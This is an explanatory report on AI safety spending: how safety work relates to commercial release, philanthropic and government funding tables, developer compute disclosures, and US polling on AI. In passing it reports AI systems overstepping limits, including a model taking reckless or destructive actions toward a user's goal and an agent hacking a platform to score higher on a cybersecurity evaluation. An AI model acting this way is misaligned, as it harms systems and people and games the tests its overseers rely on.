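# AI safety investment and the commercial deployment of advanced AI

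## What do safety work and deployment mean?

AI safety is research and practice aimed at reducing harm from artificial intelligence. The harms range from chatbots that invent facts to systems that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that could escape human control. Much of the work takes place inside frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies decide how much safety work to do and whether the results are good enough, and because they sell the models, they make money from deciding that they are.

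Developers often present safety work as something they must finish before a powerful model goes on sale. Critics reply that much of it would happen anyway because it improves the product or the developer's reputation. Part of the disagreement arises because both terms are broad. "Deployment" can mean a public launch or the first day a company's own engineers use a model, and "safety work" covers laboratory research, filters on a live product and policy papers.

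### From training to sale

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple computing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text, images and other data through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer shows it examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do, until the results meet their specification,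 so evaluation starts long before there is a product to approve or reject.

The first regular users of a new model are often the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example. Early signs in training pointed to very strong capabilities, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems. For the first time, it arranged a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend, before letting staff use an early version widely. Staff access began on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and on 7 April Anthropic announced that only a small group of partners would get access, for cyber defence. Staff had by then been using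 the model for six weeks. Anthropic also reported that early internal versions took some problematic actions, which is a good practical reason to count internal use as deployment.

Researchers define internal deployment differently. A common definition covers only systems that nobody outside the developing organisation can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, define it by task. Under their definition, a model counts if the developer uses it for work that shapes its own AI research, training or infrastructure, even when the public can buy the same model. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding product, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. The common definition would exclude that use if the version involved was already on sale. Definitions of "deploy" also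 vary. Most of those that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines can cover more than public or commercial release, and some explicitly include internal use. A promise to test a model "before deployment" may therefore require testing months earlier if deployment includes internal use.

A company can release a model to the public while restricting access to another version of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights released in two forms. Fable 5 went on general release in June 2026 with extra safeguards, chiefly on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement with a later version. According to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, it sells the model by subscription or at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of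 text) and $40 per million output tokens, and invites security teams and life scientists to apply for adjusted safeguards.

Some developers go further and publish the weights. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done so, and OpenAI did in August 2025 for the first time since 2019. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Filters on the developer's servers don't protect a copy on someone else's computer, so the safeguards have to be in the weights themselves, where a determined user can often train them away. One promising remedy in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is to remove dangerous material from the training data. This can resist such tampering ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, though it may also remove some beneficial abilities.

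### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment researchers study how to get a model to act as its developers and users intend. Interpretability is a closely related field in which researchers examine a model's internal activity for clues to what produces its behaviour. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The researchers concluded from its internal activity that the model registered these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If they are right, clearer rules alone would probably not fix the problem.

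Evaluations for dangerous abilities measure how much a model could help someone do serious harm, and they protect people only if someone acts on the results. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 separately for its ability to help with known chemical and biological weapons and with new ones. It treated the model as able to help with known weapons and judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new ones, though it acknowledged that this second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

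Safeguards limit misuse or harm after a model is deployed. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests on dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request, for instance, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

Work on policy and oversight concerns the people and institutions around the model. For example, the proposal by Charnock and colleagues lists questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally, including what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews and roughly how many employees have access. The answers would not directly make any model safer, but they would give governments and outside testers something to check.

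Safety work is loosely defined, so any count of it depends on the definition used. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers were sorted with the help of a language model. The count deliberately included research on products already in use, which an earlier count of company research had left out.

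### One piece of work, two results

Training a model to follow instructions shows why safety work is hard to separate from deployment. A base model has learned to continue text, so given the request "write a polite letter to my landlord", it may well produce more requests, because its training data includes lists of them. Post-training on human ratings makes it write the letter instead, and customers will pay for a model that does. The same training gives the developer a means of control, because a model that reliably follows instructions will also stay inside one folder, or stop, when told to. Strauss and colleagues observe that applied alignment research of this type helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence.

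However, a technique can make a model more useful to customers without making it safer. A model that follows every instruction will also follow harmful ones. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a "helpful only" version without any safeguards in some of its risk tests. Such a model might follow instructions very well, but it would not be safe. Training on human approval can also produce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which may please customers while making the answers less reliable. Judging whether a technique improved safety therefore requires knowing how it affected the risk of harm. It is not enough that an alignment team developed it or that customers liked the result. Because safety work and product work overlap, people can honestly confuse the two, or they can engage in safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary product progress as progress in safety.

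### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of safety, where there is one, an alignment tax or safety tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, an entry on a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. This cost can be money, time or lost performance. At one extreme the tax is zero, and the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more. At the other, which LessWrong's *Alignment tax* labels "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Most people expect the real tax to lie in between. For instruction-following it may even be negative, since the better-behaved model also sells better.

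Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax, the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, though in a competitive market this may require an agreement that everyone will pay it. Researchers can also try to reduce the tax by finding methods that make an aligned system cost nearly as little as an unaligned one.

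The biology filters on Fable 5 show a developer doing some of each. They guard against misuse by people, so this is a safety tax in the broad sense. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that a weaker model would answer many innocent questions instead. Anthropic accepted this loss of performance to avoid holding the whole model back for weeks or months until the filters improved. It then rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and by August had cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its own testing. Professional work in fields such as virology and drug development still went to the weaker model.

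Such a reduction can reflect a change in policy rather than a technical gain. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake, partly because customers may now use the model to discover software vulnerabilities, though not to build attacks on them. Allowing this may be sensible, but a falling error rate alone does not show whether a company has loosened its rules or improved its filter.

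### Complements and rivals

Safety work and sales are complements when more of one raises the value of the other, as with cars and petrol. A filter that blocks bioweapons requests adds little value to a model too weak to help with them. The same filter is worth all the revenue from a powerful model that the developer would not release without it. Safety work and sales are rivals when they use the same money, staff or time. For example, an engineer who spends a month on the filter does not spend it on the next product.

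Safety work and capability can be both complements and rivals, because the first relation depends on value and the second on resources. If *V*(*s*, *c*) is the value of a model with safety work *s* and capability *c*, the two are complements when an extra unit of *s* adds more to *V* at higher *c*. They are rivals when both come out of one budget *B*, so that *s* + *c* = *B*.

By Anthropic's account, safety work and deployment were complements in the case of Fable 5, because the safeguards made a general release possible. But the filter can be credited with the revenue from the release only if the company or a government would have held the model back without it. For a developer willing to sell the model unfiltered, the filter would mostly add expense and annoy customers.

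The conflict between safety work and deployment is easiest to see in delays. According to a 2024 profile in TIME, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022 but kept it in internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME judged that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. More recently, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause model training. The breach hit Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and resulted from an AI system autonomously trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks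 after two incidents of its own. Losing weeks matters to companies racing to the next release, although an uncontrolled model would also be bad for business.

A single measure can serve both safety and commercial interests, which makes its purpose hard to determine. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models. Anthropic justified this on safety grounds, saying it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable protections. But its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a heading in its system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". The restriction was at first invisible to users. Anthropic then made it visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The safety reason may be sincere, but a company with no interest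 in safety would still have had commercial grounds for the same restriction.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments about safety and business tend to conflate three claims: that safety work is growing, that it is a condition of release, and that calling it a condition benefits developers. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Safety work is a condition of release if the company would have withheld the model had the tests gone badly. A company could meet this standard while doing less safety work, by requiring one cheap test, always obeying the result and cutting the rest of its safety budget. Who imposes the condition also matters. Anthropic noted that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published safety framework that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The company chose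 to hold the model back, and it can reverse that choice more easily than it could a rule.

The claim about benefit concerns the effects of what developers say. Customers may trust a company that describes its testing as strict, and legislators may leave it alone or write its practices into law. All of this could happen whether a safety condition is genuine or exists only on paper, so evidence that a developer gains from its safety promises does not show that the promises are empty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that the company's pledge not to release models above certain capability levels without sufficient safeguards was meant to push competitors into a "race to the top".

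Growth in safety work is measured by budgets, staff and published research, and measuring it does not settle the other two questions. A developer could double its alignment team without ever letting that team delay a launch. "Growing" is also ambiguous, because a company's safety spending can rise in dollars every year while falling relative to what it spends on making its models more capable.

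## How much is spent on AI safety, and who pays?

Philanthropists, governments and frontier developers all pay for AI safety work. Philanthropic spending is the easiest to add up because many of the grants are published. Philanthropists gave between $0.2 billion and $0.6 billion in 2025, depending on what counts as safety, and by the broader definition they expect to give about three times as much in 2026. Developers may well spend more than philanthropists do, on their own safety staff and computing power, but they disclose too little for outsiders to be sure.

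### Outside funding up to 2023

In 2014 two organisations did almost all the work then called AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million. The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts spending in the field at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had a safety programme of some kind.

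These totals cover only organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the danger that an AI far beyond human ability could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They include safety researchers at companies, counted at roughly $300,000 each for salary, overheads and computing. There were very few of these researchers. Google DeepMind had three or four at the end of 2016, most of them newly arrived. With this method, as the Center for Effective Altruism pointed out, measured spending on a researcher rises about tenfold when they leave a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI, although the research may be much the same. A rise in spending can therefore overstate the rise in effort, even in totals that include company salaries.

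Estimates of annual AI safety spending in 2019 and 2020 fell between $10 million and $50 million. By 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was giving about $46 million a year to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave a little over $4 million. Together the three gave about $80 million, though this total counts some money twice because Open Philanthropy was a large donor to the Long-Term Future Fund. Figures for a single year can be misleading, since a funder may record a five-year grant in the year it signs it.

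### The totals for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still gives more than all the other funders combined. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a platform where donors fund individual projects, and it is one of the smaller funders in its own list.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
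|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Sum of the rows | about $0.57 billion | about $1.85 billion |

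Some of this money is counted twice. Coefficient, for example, gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, a three-year grant of $25.6 million. Manifund thinks the overlaps are too small to change the overall picture.

A bigger problem is that the 2025 column mostly records grants, while the 2026 column includes many plans. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation for all catastrophic risks, of which AI is only one. Its public database showed about $287 million of grants for 2026 from the two funds that Manifund counts. Coefficient has also announced three large grants that the database does not list, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. Adding all three in full brings the total to about $527 million, a little over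 half of the $1 billion.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is even less certain. In June the foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, gave its $200 million target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. The 2026 total could therefore fall well short of $1.85 billion and still be the highest so far.

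The money comes from only a few people. Coefficient, which Moskovitz funds, accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total. Moskovitz is also giving $29 million to SFF's main 2026 round, alongside $34 million from Tallinn, and has backed a new fund, Lightcone Commons. A grantee that lists four funders on its website may therefore get most of its budget from one household.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026), a forum post with a spreadsheet model attached, puts "strict" AI safety funding for 2025 at $0.22 billion, well under half of Manifund's total. The post does not break this number down, but the difference is almost certainly one of scope. Manifund's figure for Coefficient includes all of two funds, one of which, worth $85 million in 2025, is for opportunities across all global catastrophic risks. The rest includes a good deal of field-building, such as courses, events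 and career grants. A strict count is better for judging how much research is going into controlling advanced AI, while a wider one is better for judging how much money is available to build the field and influence policy. Comparing a strict early estimate with a wide recent one makes growth look faster than it was.

### Government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI models and study their risks. Britain was first, with £100 million (about $125 million at the time) in April 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute later that year and the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US Congress allowed its institute much less, up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. Canada launched one in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year. Some governments joined the international network of institutes before they had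 much to contribute. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a survey of the members by the think tank CFG, leaves out Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea because they had announced too little about their plans.

These founding sums cover different periods, so they should not be added to the yearly totals for philanthropy, but they give a sense of scale. Britain's first commitment was larger than the combined AI safety giving of Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023. The American and Canadian institutes started with budgets similar to those of medium-sized charities.

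Governments also pay for research outside their institutes, often together with the companies they are meant to scrutinise. The British institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. In America, the National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. Its newer programme with the defence research agency DARPA offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work.

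### What developers disclose

Frontier developers pay for their own safety work out of sales and investors' money, and the table doesn't include this spending. In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a small company called Conjecture had perhaps 25 to 95 safety researchers between them. If each researcher cost about twice their salary, the four companies spent roughly $32 million that year, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. This estimate probably undercounts computing power, which is expensive and which charities use much less of.

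Nobody can update that sum from public figures. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), compared with fewer than 200 in the 2023 estimate. But a total headcount does not show how many people work on safety. Even a company that wanted to publish that number would have to decide whether to count, for example, an engineer who builds misuse filters for a product that could not be sold without them.

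The version of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September does not give an amount for safety spending, although companies preparing to sell shares have to disclose a lot about their costs. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic describes safety work in the prospectus as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and tells investors that it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff.

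Anthropic has disclosed more about computing power. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, the specialised processing capacity needed for AI training and research. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in one sample week in July. Safety's share was about 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

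Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally. This is a sensible guard against safetywashing, but it leaves out of the 6% some of the dual-purpose research that people often have in mind when they call Anthropic a safety company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, so the share of staff time could be higher. The figures also cover a single week, which may not be typical. A company that had just finished a large training run, or was about to test a new model, could report quite different numbers.

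At 6% of research compute, Anthropic's safety compute costs about 0.06 × *r* × *C* a quarter, where *C* is its quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure and *r* is the fraction of that spending that goes to AI research rather than serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026, *C* was $9.86 billion. If *r* were one quarter, safety compute would have cost about $150 million that quarter, or $600 million a year at that pace. That is about what all the outside funders in Manifund's list gave in 2025. Anthropic has not published *r*, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a small share of one developer's budget can match all philanthropic funding for AI safety. It also suggests why the definition of safety work matters so much, since reclassifying a few percentage points of Anthropic's research compute could shift the total by more than most foundations give in a year.

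### Counting publications instead

Since budgets are private, another approach is to look at what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no. For each company, a regression estimated *p*(*t*), the chance that something published at time *t* was about safety, as a line that could bend at several points, with a 90% confidence interval.

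Anthropic's safety share fell over the period, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fall surprised the author most. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

This conclusion is too strong for the data. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which the count omitted. The omission lowers Anthropic's share, and would by itself produce a downward trend if more of the work has moved to that blog over time. The author also counted a short blog post and a year-long project equally, and classified both by their titles. DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, so its safety share is smaller than it would be for frontier-model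 work alone. The author acknowledges some of these problems, including the difference between listing a paper in an index and putting a post on a company's front page.

Even a perfect count of publications would not reliably show how much companies spend on safety, because developers rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better model, but many are willing to publish safety research. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety would make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. The study is a useful warning against judging companies by reputation, but it provides little evidence of how they divide their money.

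### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team and publicly promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Its remaining members moved to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had come second to new products. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

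In August 2024 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This commitment is broader than the original promise, which concerned one research programme on controlling superintelligent AI. It covers everything OpenAI counts as safety, which could include filters and routine product testing that the company would have paid for anyway. Altman gave no figures for what safety work was receiving at the time.

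The original wording was also weak because 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed quantity, while a frontier developer's total compute grows very quickly. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, it could have kept its promise by providing 20 units, spread over four years, even though they had shrunk to 2% of its total. It is hard to hold a developer to a percentage unless it states what the percentage is of, who receives it and when, and lets somebody outside check. Anthropic's 6% is better defined, but it is a measurement of one week, not a commitment.

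### A year of funding and three months of compute

Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, a research service for investors. Outside funders gave $0.57 billion to AI safety in all of 2025, which is about 6% of that figure and would cover a little over five days of Anthropic's spending at that rate. The expected total for 2026 would cover about 17 days, and the strict estimate for 2025 about two. Manifund's grants database records $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders since 2007, a little over a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in that one quarter.

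The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025, out of total operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Outside safety funding that year was about 7.7% of the compute figure. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total for the year will be about $28.7 billion. Even the full $1.85 billion of expected safety funding would be 6.5% of that, a lower percentage than in 2025 although the funding would have more than tripled.

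Anthropic uses much of its compute to answer customers' questions and some of it to support safety research, so the ratio does not compare safety spending with spending on making AI more dangerous. Outside funders also pay for different kinds of work. A charity that pays ten people to write evaluations or draft legislation needs little compute, and producing a good law may cost less than a training run. The ratio is more informative about experiments. Researchers need very large amounts of compute to study how frontier models behave during training, and no philanthropist in Manifund's list could pay for it at anything near a developer's scale. These researchers have to work with smaller models or depend on access that the developers grant.

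### Future money depends on AI companies

The next large increase in funding is likely to come from people and institutions that own shares in the developers. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

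Some of this money is already being donated. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 include a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). That is more than Manifund expects outside funders to give to AI safety in the whole year. But Amodei described the pledges as being to charity in general. Staff may prefer global health or animal welfare, and much of the money may stay in charitable accounts for years before it reaches anyone.

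PierreChuzeville tries to estimate how much money will reach AI safety each year. The model calculates this as *A* × *l* × *p* × *s*, where *A* is the value of the donors' shares, *l* is the fraction they can sell, *p* is the fraction of the proceeds they will give away each year, and *s* is the fraction of their giving that will go to strict AI safety.

In the base case, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly flat until 2035. It jumps because the model assumes that the foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn much more of their shares into cash in 2028. The founders have $78.3 billion, much less than the foundation's $221.5 billion, but they give more: $3.68 billion a year, compared with $3.17 billion. The model therefore assumes that the founders would give about 4.7% of their assets to strict AI safety each year, and the foundation 1.4%.

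These percentages are guesses about what a small number of people will choose to do, and the result is very sensitive to them. A one-percentage-point change in founder ownership changes the yearly flow by about $326 million, more than the strict total for 2025. PierreChuzeville describes the model as a scenario, not a forecast. Anthropic has since filed publicly for a share listing, so the founders' part of the jump could come before 2028, or the shares could lose value before anyone sells.

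The model's other main finding is that the field could not use this much money at first. PierreChuzeville estimates that it could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028. The surplus would reach about $20 billion by 2032, and the field would not have enough capable people and organisations to use the full yearly amount until 2033. Funders are already trying to create that capacity. Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. BlueDot had made about 1,300 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them this year, and many went to people who want to move into the field.

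AI safety has relied on volatile wealth before. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. The exchange went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and recipients had to return many of the later donations to the exchange's estate. Shares in AI developers are a very different asset from the holdings of a fraudulent exchange, but an organisation that relies on a donor's shares to pay new staff should still consider what would happen if the shares lost half their value.

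### Conflicts of interest

A funder that owns part of an AI company can lose money when safety advocates succeed. If a policy group wins a law that delays the most powerful models by a year, shares in the affected companies may fall, and so may the budget of any foundation that holds them. On PierreChuzeville's figures, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $2.2 billion, nearly nine times what Manifund expects it to spend on AI safety in 2026. The foundation might fund the group anyway, but it would have a strong reason to prefer technical research, which can improve the product, over campaigns to restrict it. Similarly, an organisation that hopes for a large donation from Anthropic's founders may hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

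The problem is not entirely new. Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021 and named Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The people or organisations behind four of the funders in Manifund's bulletin therefore invested in Anthropic early on, though they may have since sold or given away some or all of their stakes.

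Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, all of which could hurt a company like Anthropic. An early investment in Anthropic does not seem to have stopped Tallinn from paying people to argue for them. This is some evidence against the cynical view that donors with a stake in an AI company won't fund work that threatens it, but Tallinn is one donor with strong views. The same may not hold for a foundation whose whole endowment is shares in one company, or for employees who have spent years building its products.

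New donors could also make safety organisations less dependent on Coefficient. At present, an organisation that falls out with Coefficient has few other sources of large grants. Several hundred newly wealthy donors with their own opinions would give it more options, though fewer if most of them worked at the same company.

Funders have started to address their conflicts of interest. Coefficient makes grants and also invests in some for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity. In October 2026 it said that by default neither it nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, will keep a stake in these companies. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its AI policy grants might affect. According to the malaria charity, Coefficient plans to invest hundreds of millions of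 dollars this way by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is uncertain. This arrangement removes the most direct conflict, and it will pay for many nets if the shares do well. Coefficient still has some reason to care about the share price, because it has long supported the malaria charity and would presumably like it to prosper. The policy also leaves room for exceptions, since it applies only "by default".

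Astralis has a stricter rule. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools donations from more than a dozen people in several countries and says that no single donor dominates. It is now considering funding work on overseeing AI companies, and its choice of donors gives it a good claim to independence in that work. But the rule could cost it a lot of funding. In PierreChuzeville's base case, Anthropic's founders supply 54% of the money after 2028 and the OpenAI Foundation supplies the rest. Astralis could accept none of the founders' share while they still work at Anthropic.

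## How worried is the public, and does it matter to companies?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and the share has grown since 2021, but far fewer base their vote on it. Public worry has little effect on a company until it changes what people buy, where they work, how they vote or where they invest. The clearest sign of pressure so far is political, and it concerns data centres more than dangerous models. People are also using AI more, although their opinion of it has worsened.

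### Concern since 2021

Repeated questions are the best guide to a trend, because a small change in wording can shift a poll result by several points. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked concern about AI since 2021, and Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* compares voters' answers in December 2025 with those from two years earlier. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives the latest result for a question about technology in general.

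| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew Research Center | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Extremely or very worried about AI | Fox News | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | Pew Research Center | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
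| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Technology could make my own job obsolete (workers only) | Gallup, in Saad | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

Pew Research Center's main measure of concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT made the technology familiar, and has barely moved since. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a sizeable change would probably have shown up. However, concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

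Pew's question also measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone who goes from slightly worried to very worried gives the same answer both times. The Fox News question does measure strength, and its figure rose seven points over two years while Pew's stayed flat. The most likely explanation is that many people who were already worried became more worried.

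In Quinnipiac's March survey of 1,397 adults, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four. The other seven points match a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. Worry therefore also seems to have grown among people who had been undecided, and more of the increase seems to have come from them than from AI's supporters.

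Other polls show how widespread the worry is, but not how it has changed over time. In March 2026, 57% of respondents to an NBC poll said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, according to Fast Company. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

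Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a similar figure, 63%, for February, but that does not show that opinion held steady between the two polls. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents. YouGov (2026) found 71% choosing "too fast" in early May. Differences between pollsters are large enough to hide a real change in opinion or to make one appear when opinion has not changed.

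### How much AI weighs against other issues

Salience is how much an issue weighs against others when people decide what to do. A voter can be worried about AI and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living and 75% for healthcare. The Counterfactual, a blog that advocates for AI safety donors to spend billions on media and politics, cites this result to argue that support for AI regulation is broad but is not driving votes.

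Open-ended questions give an even lower figure. Each month Gallup asks people to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. From January to July 2026, "advancement of computers/technology" never got above 1% (Gallup, 2026). This probably understates concern about AI a little, since someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might well answer "unemployment". But unemployment never got above 3%, so there can't be many such people.

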